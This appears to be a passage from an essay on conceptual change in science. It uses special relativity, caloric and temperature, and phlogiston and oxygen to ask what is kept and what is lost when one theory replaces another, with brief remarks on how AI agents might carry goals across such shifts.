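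Full equivalence is rare when one theory replaces another, but the test can show exactly what is missing. *Comparing Classical and Relativistic Kinematics in First-Order Logic* (Lefever and Székely, 2017) compares special relativity with the nineteenth-century theory of motion, which included an ether, leaving out mass and force. It proves that the two theories become definitionally equivalent if the concept of an observer at rest in the ether is added to special relativity. Every relativistic axiom also translates into a theorem of the classical theory. *Distances between formal theories* (2018) counts how many concepts separate two theories and puts this pair at a distance of one. The distance for theories that include forces is still an open question.

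This result is striking because Kuhn thought the words for space and time were the hardest to translate between Newton and Einstein. He could still reply that a definition which gets the logic right may not capture what a speaker meant by "time". Weatherall gives an extreme example. The same mathematics describes a pollen grain jittering in water and a share price, so one can replace "position" with "price" throughout and preserve every inference. But a fall in the share price would not satisfy someone who wanted the grain to drift left. Weatherall concludes that a translation must also preserve what the theories predict about observations. Wentworth and Lorell build in this requirement, since Alice and Bob observe the same things.

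Two theories can agree about every observation and still not translate equally well in both directions. Newton's theory of gravity has a version with no gravitational force, in which bodies follow the straightest paths through curved spacetime. The two versions predict the same motions, but several different force fields in the original correspond to one curvature. Clark Glymour concluded that they are different theories. Weatherall answers that they are equivalent if physicists treat those force fields as descriptions of one situation, and that this choice has to be made before logic can settle the question. Someone who cared which force field was real would find nothing in the curved version that corresponds to the difference.

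### Detecting when a concept needs more than adjustment

People in the middle of a theory change have only the old theory, which has begun to fail, so they can't yet compare it with a new one. They must decide whether to adjust it or add something new. *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (Olivieri and Hernández, 2026) proposes a test that AI systems could use to make this decision. The test fits a candidate law separately to the conditions where the old theory works and to the new conditions, then checks whether the two fitted versions agree under conditions in between.

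In Galileo's theory speeds add, so *w* = *u* + *v*. If we can adjust this rule only by a constant *k*, it becomes *w* = *k*(*u* + *v*). At low speeds the best *k* is 1. When *u* and *v* are both half the speed of light, the true combined speed is 0.8 of the speed of light, so the best *k* is 0.8. When they are both a quarter of the speed of light, the low-speed version gives 0.5 and the high-speed version 0.4, but the true figure is 0.47. Einstein's rule, *w* = (*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*/*c*²), fits all three cases without refitting, but it uses a speed *c* that is the same for every observer, which Galileo's theory does not allow.

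Olivieri and Hernández score each candidate by adding up penalties for poor fit, disagreement in the overlap, broken constraints, failure to recover the old law where it worked, and complexity. If an adjusted version of the old law scores best, the old concepts are enough. If every adjustment scores badly and a candidate with a new concept scores well, the theory's language needs extending. In their benchmark, the intended candidate usually had the best score.

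However, the benchmark supplied the candidates, so the program had to prefer Einstein's rule but not invent it. Stanford argued that scientists regularly fail to think of the right alternative in the first place. The score also doesn't determine what to do with a goal that assumes Galileo's rule. Suppose someone wanted two probes, which leave the Earth in opposite directions at half the speed of light, to recede from each other at the speed of light. They would do so under Galileo's rule, but under Einstein's an observer on either probe finds the other receding at 0.8 of that speed, and even faster probes would never reach the speed of light. The person could settle for 0.8, ask for probes that come as close to the limit as possible, or decide that the goal made sense only in Galileo's terms.

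## Heat and temperature: a substance dropped and a quantity kept

When physicists gave up caloric in the nineteenth century, they lost much less than the person with the two probes. Earlier physicists had already separated the quantities they measured from the fluid they thought was responsible for them, and physicists still use most of those quantities.

### Separating heat from temperature

Early eighteenth-century chemists often believed that a thermometer measured how much heat a body contains. Bodies left together in a room all reach the same thermometer reading, so the Dutch professors Herman Boerhaave and Pieter van Musschenbroek concluded that a cubic foot of gold holds as much heat as a cubic foot of feathers.

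Joseph Black, in *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, replied that they had confused the quantity of heat with its intensity. Black, who began lecturing in Glasgow in 1757, drew his evidence from an experiment in Boerhaave's own book. If you mix equal volumes of water at 100 and 150 degrees, the mixture settles at 125. If the warmer liquid is quicksilver (mercury), the mixture settles at 120. The quicksilver loses 30 degrees and the water gains only 20, although the heat that left one entered the other. So quicksilver needs only two-thirds as much heat per degree as the same volume of water. (The modern figure is a little under half.) Black called the heat a body needs per degree its capacity for heat, and the capacity of a unit weight is now called specific heat.

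Black's second argument came from melting. He pointed out that if ice at its melting point needed only a little more heat to become water, as most people supposed, a thaw would turn a winter's snow into a flood within minutes. He put a lump of ice into an equal quantity of water at 176 °F and ended up with water just ready to freeze. The warm water had cooled by 144 degrees, or 80 on the centigrade scale, and the ice had melted without getting any warmer. Black called the heat that had disappeared "latent". This heat can reappear. Still water can cool several degrees below freezing without turning to ice, and when someone shakes it, part of it freezes and its temperature jumps to the freezing point.

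Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, quotes the remark that the modern science of heat began with the distinction between heat and temperature. The distinction split an older concept, since "heat" had covered both what a thermometer measures and what melting ice absorbs. When a cook turns up the heat under a pan of boiling water, the water absorbs more heat in Black's sense but gets no hotter.

### Caloric as an explanation

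Black wrote of "the matter of heat", but his measurements did not depend on what heat is. Antoine Lavoisier treated heat as a weightless fluid, caloric, whose particles repel one another and are attracted to ordinary matter. He also gave caloric a part in his chemistry of oxygen. Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, list what the caloric theory explained. For example, the repulsion between particles explained why bodies expand when heated and why heat spreads from hot bodies to cold ones.

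Two schools of believers in caloric accepted Black's measurements of latent heat but explained them differently. Lavoisier's school held that caloric combined chemically with the particles of the melting ice and so stopped affecting thermometers. William Irvine's followers held that water has a larger capacity for heat than ice, so melting is like widening a bucket, which then needs more liquid to stay at the same level.

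In an early memoir, Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace declined to decide whether heat was a fluid or a motion of particles. They adopted only what both hypotheses implied, that the quantity of free heat stays the same when bodies are simply mixed.

### Trusting a thermometer without a theory of temperature

All these measurements relied on thermometers, which nobody could check independently. In the 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang reconstructed how physicists dealt with this problem.

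People start with the feeling of hot and cold. They notice that a liquid in a glass tube rises when things feel hotter, and this gives them a thermoscope, an instrument that shows whether something is hotter or colder but has no numbers. Once they trust it, they can use it to correct the senses they relied on to accept it. A bowl of lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water, but the thermoscope shows a single level for the bowl.

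The next step is to look for fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling water turned out to be a poor one. Jean-André De Luc removed the dissolved air from some water and heated it to about 112 °C before it boiled. The temperature of the steam above boiling water was much steadier, and in 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended using the steam instead. Chang calls this procedure epistemic iteration, in which each standard rests on an earlier, rougher one and then corrects it.

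Two fixed points don't settle the degrees between them. To check that mercury expands evenly with temperature, you would need to know the temperature already. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU's lecture notes on Chang's book, describes how De Luc tried to avoid this problem. He mixed ice-cold and boiling water in known proportions and calculated what the temperature should be. On a scale that put boiling at 80, a thermometer in the half-and-half mixture should have read 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury.

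De Luc calculated the temperature of mixtures of hot and cold water by assuming that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton, an Irvinist, argued that the true temperature of the mixtures was higher than De Luc's figure, and René-Just Haüy, who followed Lavoisier, argued that it was lower. Dalton and Haüy held different versions of the theory of heat, so the theory could not settle the matter.

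In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers that assumes only that a body has one temperature at a time. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, instruments of that type must agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 354 and another, made with different glass, read 360.5. Two air thermometers filled at different densities differed by only 0.3 of a degree at about 340. The test might not have singled out one type, since two types could each have passed and still disagreed with each other.

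Laplace had already argued for air thermometers in 1821, using a calculation about the forces between particles of caloric. Regnault chose the same instrument without relying on that calculation, so his choice still stood when scientists abandoned caloric.

### The speed of sound

The caloric theory's most impressive success concerned the speed of sound. Sound travels through air as a series of compressions, and Newton assumed that the pressure of air rises in proportion to its density, as it does at a constant temperature. On that assumption, the speed of sound is √(*P*/*ρ*), where *P* is the pressure and *ρ* the density. At 0 °C, a pressure of about 101,300 pascals and a density of about 1.293 kilograms per cubic metre give a speed of 280 metres per second. The measured speed is about 331 metres per second.

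Truesdell, in *The Tragicomical History*, describes how Leonhard Euler and others ruled out several suggested causes of the error in the predicted speed of sound, including impurities in the air and the shape of the wave. Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the correct speed follows if pressure rises as a suitable power of density, but he could not explain why it would.

Laplace's reason was that air warms when it is compressed. LSE's *Chang's Challenge from Caloric* explains that Laplace thought squeezing air drove caloric out of its latent state and into the "sensible" state that affects a thermometer. A sound vibration is too quick for this heat to escape, so the heat raises the pressure further. In 1816 Laplace announced that Newton's figure must be multiplied by the square root of *γ*, the heat that warms air by one degree at constant pressure divided by the heat that does so at constant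 volume. For air *γ* is about 1.4, which raises Newton's figure from 280 to 331.

Siméon-Denis Poisson derived the same result in 1823 without Laplace's particles of caloric. In numbers, the argument for air at 0 °C runs as follows:

1. Warm the air by 1 degree at constant pressure. This takes an amount of heat *C*ₚ, and the air expands by 1/273 of its volume.
2. Compress it suddenly to its original volume, so that no heat gets in or out. It warms by a further *x* degrees.
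3. Cool it at constant volume to its original temperature. It falls by 1 + *x* degrees and gives out heat *C*ᵥ(1 + *x*).
4. The air is back where it began, so the heat it gave out equals the heat it took in. Then 1 + *x* = *C*ₚ/*C*ᵥ = *γ*, and *x* is 0.4.

Compressing air by 1/273 therefore raises its pressure by 1/273, as Newton thought, and by another 0.4/273 because compression warms it. The air resists compression 1.4 times as strongly as Newton assumed, so sound travels √1.4 times as fast as he calculated.

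Independent evidence supported the correction. In 1808 Poisson calculated from the measured speed of sound that air must warm by a degree when it shrinks by 1/116 of its volume. Experiments that Clément and Desormes published in 1819, which did not involve sound, gave a similar value.

### Psillos and Chang on what did the work

The caloric theory is on Laudan's list of successful theories that were later abandoned, and Psillos made it a test case for selective realism. He argued that Laplace needed to assume only that no heat escapes during a vibration, which physicists still accept, and not that heat is a material fluid. He also argued that leading scientists of the time were not committed to the fluid's existence, citing the cautious passage in Lavoisier and Laplace's memoir among other evidence.

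*Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (Chang 2003) answers that beliefs about material caloric, which later theories rejected, were central to caloric theory's successes. There is good evidence that Laplace thought in these terms. In the nineteenth century, Whewell wrote in *History of Thermotics* that Laplace's hypothesis about gases depends entirely on heat being material. He cited Ampère's remark that vibrations could not repel one another as particles of caloric were supposed to.

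The calculation supports Psillos. Truesdell reports that the quantities Laplace used to describe attractions and repulsions cancel out of every formula that concerns heat and work. Anyone in 1823 could have seen this from Poisson's version. Laplace's derivation does not depend on the fluid, though the fluid may have led him to the idea.

Psillos's argument succeeds less fully than this suggests, because Poisson discarded the particles but kept another part of the caloric theory. Poisson's fourth step wrongly assumes that heat is conserved. The sudden compression takes slightly more work than the air did in expanding, and the difference comes out as extra heat. For a one-degree step the error is less than a tenth of one per cent, and it vanishes as the steps get smaller, so the answer is exactly right. By the test of Vickers and Alai, a realist should have believed only that heat is conserved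 in very small cycles, but nobody in 1823 had a reason to prefer that odd restriction to the simple law.

Chang also argues that even when a belief survives, this is no reason to think it true. Psillos replies that truth best explains why so many successful assumptions survive repeated changes of theory. Some philosophers think that history cannot settle the dispute, since each side can select its own episodes. Cañas (2025) disagrees in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, arguing that ordinary standards of historical accuracy are enough to decide between the rival readings of what Black and Lavoisier said about the fluid.

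### Giving up caloric

Mendoza's *A Sketch for a History of Early Thermodynamics* summarises the usual story, in which Count Rumford in 1798 and Humphry Davy in 1799 overthrew the fluid theory and James Joule completed the work half a century later. Rumford bored metal with a blunt tool and brought 26.5 pounds of water to the boil in two and a half hours. The boring produced only about 270 grams of metal powder, and the heat showed no sign of running out. He also showed that the powder had the same specific heat as solid metal, and concluded that the powder could not have supplied the heat. *Theory of Heat and Carnot's Principle* points out that this argument was not quite conclusive. Black's distinction explains why, because two bodies can need the same heat per degree and still contain different amounts of heat.

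According to lecture notes from NYU, the usual story about caloric is a myth. Between 1830 and 1850 many physicists believed that heat was a vibration of the ether, so caloric had serious rivals before thermodynamics replaced it. Others avoided the question of what heat is. The Victorian Web notes that Joseph Fourier's mathematical theory of how heat spreads through solids, published in 1822, did not use caloric.

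Joule then showed that stirring water warms it in fixed proportion to the work done, so heat can be made. This contradicted the assumption that William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had just used to define temperature. Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that when an ideal engine takes heat from a hot body and delivers it to a cold one, the work it yields depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether it runs on steam or air. Carnot thought that all the heat reached the cold body, as water reaches the bottom of a mill wheel. In 1848 Thomson proposed a scale on which a unit of heat does the same work for each degree it falls.

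By 1854 he accepted that the engine turns some of its heat into work, and he changed the definition so that the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. An ideal engine that takes 1,000 joules of heat from boiling water at 373.15 kelvins gives out 732 joules to melting ice at 273.15 kelvins and does 268 joules of work.

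The two definitions give different numbers. If both scales put melting ice at 0 and boiling water at 100, 50 on the second is about 54 on the first. The first also has no lowest temperature. Thomson preferred the second partly because it stayed close to the air thermometer. He and Joule then measured how real gases depart from ideal ones and used the results to correct the air thermometer, another example of the iteration Chang describes.

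Thomson's engine gives out less heat than it takes in, but heat divided by temperature stays the same, since 1,000/373.15 and 732/273.15 are both 2.68. Rudolf Clausius later called this quantity entropy. So a modern physicist would say that energy is conserved in a mixture, where Black assumed that caloric was, but that entropy passes through Carnot's engine undiminished. Laplace's calculation fits the reading of caloric as entropy. He found that the heat in a portion of air must depend only on *p*^(1/*γ*)/*ρ*, where *p* is its pressure and *ρ* its density, and the entropy of an ideal gas depends on the same combination.

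Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, argues that accidents of vocabulary mislead philosophers here, because dropping a word can hide what a new theory keeps from the old one. Physicists could have kept "caloric" as a name for entropy. "Caloric" then looks much like Newton's "mass" on Field's account, since each word had two good candidates for its referent that its users had no reason to distinguish. Physicists kept the word "mass" for one of its candidates, but they gave both candidates for "caloric" new names.

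### Later definitions of temperature

In an ideal gas, the average kinetic energy of the molecules as they move about is 3*kT*/2, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. This relation fails for a piece of copper, so it cannot be a general definition of temperature, though popular accounts often present it as one. In copper at room temperature, the electrons that carry current have the average kinetic energy of gas molecules at more than 30,000 kelvins, because quantum mechanics prevents the electrons from all settling into slow states.

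A more general definition starts from entropy. Ludwig Boltzmann connected a body's entropy *S* with the number *W* of microscopic arrangements it could be in, through *S* = *k* ln *W*. The definition sets temperature *T* by 1/*T* = d*S*/d*E*, the rate at which entropy rises as the body gains energy *E*. When two bodies touch, energy flows to whichever gains more entropy from each joule, and it stops when the rates are equal. This implies Black's law that bodies in contact come to the same temperature, and the definition gives the ordinary temperatures for copper and gases.

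It also allows temperatures below zero. For example, ten atomic magnets in a magnetic field can each point either along the field, with low energy, or against it, with high energy. The middle column shows how many arrangements have exactly the stated number of high-energy magnets, and the last column shows how many have that number or fewer.

| High-energy magnets | Arrangements | Arrangements with this many or fewer |
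|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 56 |
| 3 | 120 | 176 |
| 5 | 252 | 638 |
| 7 | 120 | 968 |
| 8 | 45 | 1,013 |

Beyond five, adding energy reduces the number of arrangements, so d*S*/d*E* is negative and so is *T*. Such a system gains entropy by losing energy, so despite its negative temperature it gives energy to any ordinary body, however hot. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced this state in the nuclei of a lithium fluoride crystal in 1951, and it lasted for minutes while the rest of the crystal stayed near room temperature. The kinetic definition allows no negative values, and these magnets do not move from place to place.

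Jörn Dunkel and Stefan Hilbert argued in 2014 that physicists should count as in the last column, where the number always rises and temperature never goes below zero. Critics replied that bodies in equilibrium would then sometimes have different temperatures. That is a serious drawback, because Black's law makes thermometers useful.

The definition of the kelvin has changed too. From 1954 it was defined by the temperature at which ice, water and vapour coexist, set at exactly 273.16 kelvins, and physicists measured Boltzmann's constant. Since May 2019 the constant has been set at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and physicists measure the temperature instead, so 273.16 could turn out to be slightly wrong. Kuhn's two students of "mass" differed in the same way over which law was fixed and which was a discovery. The best measurements behind the new value used the speed of sound in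 a gas and Laplace's formula for it.

### Whether it is still the same concept

Feyerabend claimed in 1962 that "temperature" and "entropy" in the kinetic theory are incommensurable with the same words in the older thermodynamics, which does not refer to molecules. Thermodynamic temperature is defined using ideal engines that obey the second law without exception. In the kinetic theory that law is only overwhelmingly probable, so nothing in the theory exactly fits the old definition.

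He was right that the definitions are not equivalent, and copper shows that "temperature" never simply meant average kinetic energy. But the mismatch is tiny. In a cubic centimetre of air surrounded by air at a steady temperature, the average kinetic energy of the molecules varies by about two parts in ten billion. The old concept is a limiting case of the new one, just as Newton's momentum is a limiting case of Einstein's, and physicists calibrate both against the same instruments.

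Feyerabend also held that incommensurable theories cannot contradict each other. Votsis and Schurz reject the equivalent claim for caloric and the kinetic theory, which differ more than the pair he discussed. Scientists on each side understood the other, agreed on readings of temperature and weight, and designed experiments to test both theories. The theories also contradict each other, because heat is a substance in one and a process in the other, and they could not do so without sharing some meanings. If scientists could communicate this well while disagreeing about what heat is, it is hard to see why they could not do so when their theories disagree about whether a law has rare exceptions.

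De Blanc's agent, which had to keep a region at a certain temperature, could therefore have carried its goal over to a quantum model, because the definition by entropy still works there and matches the old one wherever the old one worked. The agent would have trouble only with something like Purcell and Pound's crystal, which had two temperatures at once, so that it could obey and disobey "keep it at 20 degrees" at the same time.

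## Phlogiston and oxygen: why one concept was dropped and the other kept

Lavoisier used caloric to explain fire as well as heat, so when physicists gave up caloric, chemists had to give up part of his account of oxygen. They still kept the word "oxygen", though they had already dropped "phlogiston", the name of a substance that earlier chemists thought escaped from burning things. Chang (2011), in *The Persistence of Epistemic Objects Through Scientific Change*, argues that scientists have often been careless about which concepts they keep or drop, and uses oxygen and phlogiston as his example.

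### What phlogiston explained

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl coined the word "phlogiston" in the early eighteenth century from the Greek for "combustible". He held that anything that can burn contains phlogiston and releases it when it burns. In his theory, wood releases its phlogiston and leaves ash. A metal heated in air releases phlogiston and leaves a dull powder, which chemists called a calx, and iron does the same slowly when it rusts. A metal is therefore a compound of its calx and phlogiston.

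Phlogiston theory explained smelting. Charcoal burns almost completely, so phlogistonists, the chemists who accepted the theory, thought it was rich in phlogiston. They believed that when a smelter heated a calx with charcoal, phlogiston passed into the calx and turned it into metal. The theory also explained why metals resemble one another. Iron, copper and tin are all shiny and easy to beat into shape, although their ores look like quite different kinds of earth. Phlogistonists could attribute the likeness to the phlogiston in every metal.

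Joseph Priestley extended the phlogiston theory to gases. A candle in a sealed jar goes out before the wax is used up, and he explained this by supposing that air can absorb only so much phlogiston. In 1774 he heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas. He tested it with "nitrous air" (nitric oxide), which reacts with breathable air to form a gas that dissolves in water, so the mixture shrinks more when the air is better. By this test the new gas was four to five times as good as ordinary air, which is about right, since the gas was oxygen and ordinary air is 21 per cent oxygen. Priestley concluded that it was air without phlogiston, which could therefore absorb the most, and named it "dephlogisticated air".

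Weight was the worst problem for phlogiston theory. In 1772 the French chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that metals in general gain weight when they turn into calx. A hundred grams of mercury, for instance, makes 108 grams of calx, although according to the theory the mercury has lost phlogiston.

### Lavoisier's oxygen

Lavoisier gave the French Academy three sealed notes on burning. In the first he proposed that phosphorus absorbs air as it burns, and in the second that it also releases phlogiston. In the third he suggested that chemists could explain burning without phlogiston. He came to believe that a metal is a simple substance, that its calx is the metal combined with oxygen, and that charcoal turns a calx back into metal by taking the oxygen away.

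In 1783 Priestley seemed to have direct evidence of phlogiston. He heated the calx of lead in a jar of "inflammable air" (hydrogen), which he took to be phlogiston. The calx turned into lead and the volume of gas fell, as if the calx were absorbing it. Lavoisier's answer relied on Henry Cavendish's discovery that a spark turns a mixture of inflammable air and dephlogisticated air (oxygen) into water. If water is a compound of the two gases, then the calx had given its oxygen to the inflammable air and formed water. The small amount produced would have been hard to notice because Priestley's jar stood over water.

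In 1785 Lavoisier tried to prove in public that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen by passing steam through a red-hot gun barrel filled with iron. The iron gained weight, hydrogen came out of the other end, and the weights added up. He reported that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 of a pound of oxygen. The modern figure is 0.888, so the phlogistonists who doubted his precision were right, though his conclusion about water was correct.

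He also made three claims about oxygen that turned out to be false:

- **Acids.** He believed that every acid contains oxygen, and "oxygen" means "acid-former".
- **Heat and light.** He took oxygen gas to be oxygen combined with caloric. A fire was hot because the gas let go of its caloric when the oxygen joined the fuel. Gunpowder was awkward for this account, because its oxygen is already in a solid.
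- **Burning.** He held that things burn only in oxygen.

In 1790 the German chemist Johann Friedrich Westrumb showed that a wide range of substances burn in chlorine. Prussic acid (hydrogen cyanide) already looked like an acid without oxygen, and in 1810 Humphry Davy argued that hydrochloric acid contains none either. The historian Robert Siegfried dated the failure of Lavoisier's central assumptions to about 1815.

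### Why the word "oxygen" stayed

Chang argues that chemists kept the concept of oxygen because the procedures associated with it still worked. A chemist who no longer believed Lavoisier's theory of acids could still heat the calx of mercury, collect the gas and watch it relight a glowing splint.

But the procedures that gave "phlogiston" its meaning still work too. Charcoal still turns calx into metal, most metals give off inflammable air in acid, and lead calx turns into lead in a jar of that gas. A student could do all this today and write "add phlogiston" wherever the textbook has "reduce". Kim (2008), in *The ‘Instrumental’ Reality of Phlogiston*, similarly argues that phlogiston was as real as any other chemical substance in French chemistry, to the extent that chemists obtained it through laboratory operations and gave it a place in their tables of affinity, which ranked how readily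 substances combine.

An obvious difference is that chemists could collect oxygen in bottles. When the theory of acids failed, they still had a gas to revise their beliefs about, and on a causal account of reference the word "oxygen" still referred to it. Some phlogistonists thought they had bottled phlogiston too, in the form of inflammable air, but they could not agree on this. The difference gives a good reason to expect "oxygen" to outlast a bad theory. However, Lavoisier did not consistently require that a substance could be collected, since his own table of simple substances included caloric, which nobody had ever bottled or weighed.

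### Whether chemists should have kept phlogiston

Chang's 2012 book *Is Water H₂O?* argues that chemists should have kept the phlogiston theory alongside Lavoisier's. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch 2015) summarizes this argument in order to attack it. On Chang's view, each side solved the problems it thought important, and both were wrong by modern standards. Lavoisier's side valued simplicity, the phlogistonists valued completeness, and no evidence could show which mattered more. Chang's earlier paper *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* argues that chemists adopted Lavoisier's theory more slowly and less unanimously than historians have supposed.

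Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018), in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*, reply by comparing the theories available in 1790 and 1791, topic by topic. On dephlogisticated air alone, the phlogistonists disagreed widely. Cavendish thought it was water without its phlogiston. The Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele thought it was a "saline principle" with some water and a little phlogiston. In 1786 Priestley described it both as a simple substance and as a compound of nitric acid and heat, and by 1790 he thought it was about nine-tenths water. None of these theories won over the other leading chemists. Lavoisier had one consistent account, which anyone could test by repeating his experiments. Blumenthal and Ladyman concede that some of his generalisations had already faced difficulties, but still find the comparison overwhelmingly in his favour and place the turning point in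 1785.

Kusch disputes Chang's picture of a slow transition. In France, 45 authors had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's chemistry by 1789 and another 24 did so publicly in the 1790s, while six held out. Three of the chemists Chang lists as resisting or undecided were dead by 1786. Kusch also denies that there was a single phlogiston theory to keep. *The Reality of Phlogiston in Great Britain* (Stewart 2012) traces how British chemists who worked on gases developed a conception of phlogiston different from the French one.

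A dispute over mercury calx settled the question in Germany. In 1790 and 1791 several phlogistonists claimed that freshly made calx gives off no oxygen, and that Lavoisier's samples must have absorbed water from the air. Lavoisier's supporters in Berlin repeated the experiment many times and found oxygen every time. Their opponents then accepted that the calx gave off oxygen but said it came from the water. They proposed a two-stage test, driving off all the water and then heating the calx. This test was nearly impossible to pass, because they would have taken any oxygen in the second stage as proof that the first had failed. In 1793 Sigismund Hermbstädt tested calx that his opponents had sent him, with more than a dozen witnesses present, including his opponents' students. The gas weighed as much as the calx had lost, and resistance collapsed within months.

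Kusch concludes that chemists had excellent reasons to side with Lavoisier even if no experiment compelled them, because by then they had good grounds to trust his side's laboratory work. Blumenthal and Ladyman argue in *On Apparently "Crucial" Experiments and Theory Choice in Chemistry* that two experiments, which people on different sides saw as turning points, did decide between testable hypotheses.

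These replies show that chemists were right to prefer Lavoisier's theory to the phlogiston theories then available. It is less clear that they also had to drop the concept of phlogiston. The mercury trials showed that the calx contains oxygen, but they did not test whether the metal also loses something, as Lavoisier had supposed of phosphorus in his second note. Modern chemists think the metal does lose something, since it gives up electrons to the oxygen it combines with.

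Nobody in 1790 had evidence of electrons, and chemists had little reason to keep a weightless extra substance that made no new predictions. Chang suggests that phlogiston might have led chemists to the electron sooner, because many eighteenth-century authors linked it with electricity. Kusch answers that these authors agreed about neither phlogiston nor electricity, and that Cavendish and Richard Kirwan identified phlogiston with gases or other things that could be weighed. The leading expert on the link, Martinus van Marum, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better.

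### What "dephlogisticated air" referred to

If Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" referred to nothing, he said nothing true when he reported that a flame burns brightly in it. If it always referred to oxygen, he referred to something real even when he had in mind only air with its phlogiston removed, which does not exist.

Philip Kitcher's solution is to consider each use separately. He argues that a scientific term can have several ways of acquiring a referent, which together make up its "reference potential", and that each use relies on one of them. When Priestley wrote that his chest felt light after he breathed dephlogisticated air, he was referring to the gas he had made, which was oxygen. When he used the phrase for whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air, he relied on a description that fits nothing, so that use had no referent. For Kitcher, then, each use of Priestley's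 phrase is unambiguous, whereas Field treats Newton's "mass" as ambiguous between two quantities every time Newton uses it.

It is hard to tell the uses apart. In the sentence "Dephlogisticated air keeps a candle alight for longer because it can absorb more phlogiston," the first half seems to be about the gas in the jar, while the explanation seems to depend on phlogiston theory. Priestley would have said that he meant the same thing throughout. If we choose whichever reading makes more of his sentences true, we are using modern chemistry to decide what he meant, and Stanford's complaint about hindsight applies.

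For some purposes, we don't need to decide whether "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen. Priestley suggested that the gas might help people with diseased lungs. A patient who hoped to breathe dephlogisticated air for that reason wanted the gas in Priestley's jar, and a doctor can supply the same gas under the name "oxygen."

### Phlogiston and electrons

Cavendish offered a simple translation in 1785, when he wrote that taking dephlogisticated air (oxygen) out of a substance amounts to adding phlogiston to it. On this reading, phlogiston is a sort of negative oxygen. The translation works for smelting but fails when a metal burns in chlorine, because there is no oxygen to add or remove.

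Electrons do better. Schurz and Votsis (2014), in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, compare the two theories reaction by reaction. They match the release of phlogiston with giving up electrons, and the uptake of phlogiston with accepting them:

| Reaction | Phlogiston theory | Modern chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Metal heated in air | The metal releases phlogiston and leaves calx | The metal gives electrons to oxygen and combines with it |
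| Metal dissolved in acid | Phlogiston escapes as inflammable air, and the calx joins the acid to make a salt | The metal gives electrons to hydrogen ions, which escape as hydrogen, and a salt remains |
| Calx heated with charcoal | Charcoal gives phlogiston to the calx | Charcoal gives electrons to the metal and carries off the oxygen |
| Calx heated in inflammable air | The calx absorbs phlogiston | Hydrogen gives electrons to the metal and forms water with the oxygen |

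Chlorine shows how closely losing phlogiston can match losing electrons. Scheele, who discovered chlorine, called it "dephlogisticated marine acid", meaning hydrochloric acid that has lost phlogiston. Chemists make it by removing electrons from the chloride in the acid. Lavoisier's allies renamed it "oxygenated muriatic acid", a worse name because chlorine contains no oxygen. Chemists now call any loss of electrons "oxidation", even when no oxygen is involved, as when a metal burns in chlorine. They therefore use Lavoisier's word for something closer to what Stahl's followers meant by losing phlogiston.

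Schurz's *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence* argues that such matches are not accidental. A chemist who saw iron rust could infer that it was rich in phlogiston and predict that acid would turn it into a salt. A modern chemist makes the same prediction by inferring that iron gives up electrons easily. The same tests reveal both properties, so within the range of those tests, whatever has one has the other. Schurz proves a general theorem that if a property in an old theory connects what happens in two or more kinds of circumstance, and the new theory reaches the same predictions through its own hidden properties, then the new theory contains a counterpart to the old property. The main further condition is that neither theory implies anything about which circumstances experimenters choose. The theorem does not guarantee a counterpart for a property that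 explains only one kind of event. This need for more than one kind of circumstance resembles Wentworth and Lorell's requirement that separate observations each reveal a concept.

The theorem covers only predictions that the two theories share. Copper also turns to calx in air, but it does not give off inflammable air in hydrochloric acid, because it gives electrons to oxygen but not to hydrogen ions. The match therefore holds only for metals more reactive than hydrogen, unless metals can be more or less rich in phlogiston.

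Schurz finds modern counterparts for "rich in phlogiston" and "releases phlogiston", but he does not conclude that phlogiston was the electron, because the tests left the nature of phlogiston itself open. Phlogistonists were right about how these properties relate to what people observe, but wrong that a special substance escapes from the metal. The metal's electrons pass to the oxygen, which stays in the calx, so the calx weighs more than the metal did. Schurz and Votsis accept that phlogiston theory could not explain this gain in weight.

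Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, agrees that phlogiston theory described some real causal or law-like structure and that some of its central terms can count as referring. But he thinks that realists should not base their argument on whether terms refer, and that ontic structural realism easily accounts for the example. This is consistent with his later defence, with Blumenthal, of the chemists who abandoned phlogiston, because a theory can describe real relations and still be worse than its rival.

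### Asking what the concept was for

Since the word "oxygen" survived false claims and the word "phlogiston" disappeared despite true ones, the fate of a word is a poor guide to what people lost. It is better to list the practices, explanations and problems that the concept served, and check whether its successor serves them:

| What phlogiston did | Lavoisier's chemistry in 1790 | Chemistry today |
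|---|---|---|
| Guided the smelting of metals | Charcoal removes oxygen | Charcoal removes oxygen and supplies electrons |
| Helped people judge air | Good air has enough oxygen | The same |
| Explained why metals are alike | No explanation, as each metal is a separate element | Metals have loosely held electrons |
| Explained the heat of a fire | Oxygen gas releases caloric | Fuel and oxygen release energy as they combine |

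Smelters and people who tested air lost nothing when chemists dropped phlogiston around 1790, but chemistry could no longer explain why metals are alike. This Kuhn loss lasted until 1900, when the physicist Paul Drude explained the shared properties of metals by the recently discovered electron. The loss of an explanation for why pieces of matter attract one another was also temporary. Oxygen lost an explanatory role too, because it no longer explains acids. Chemists now explain them mainly by hydrogen, but they kept the name "oxygen."

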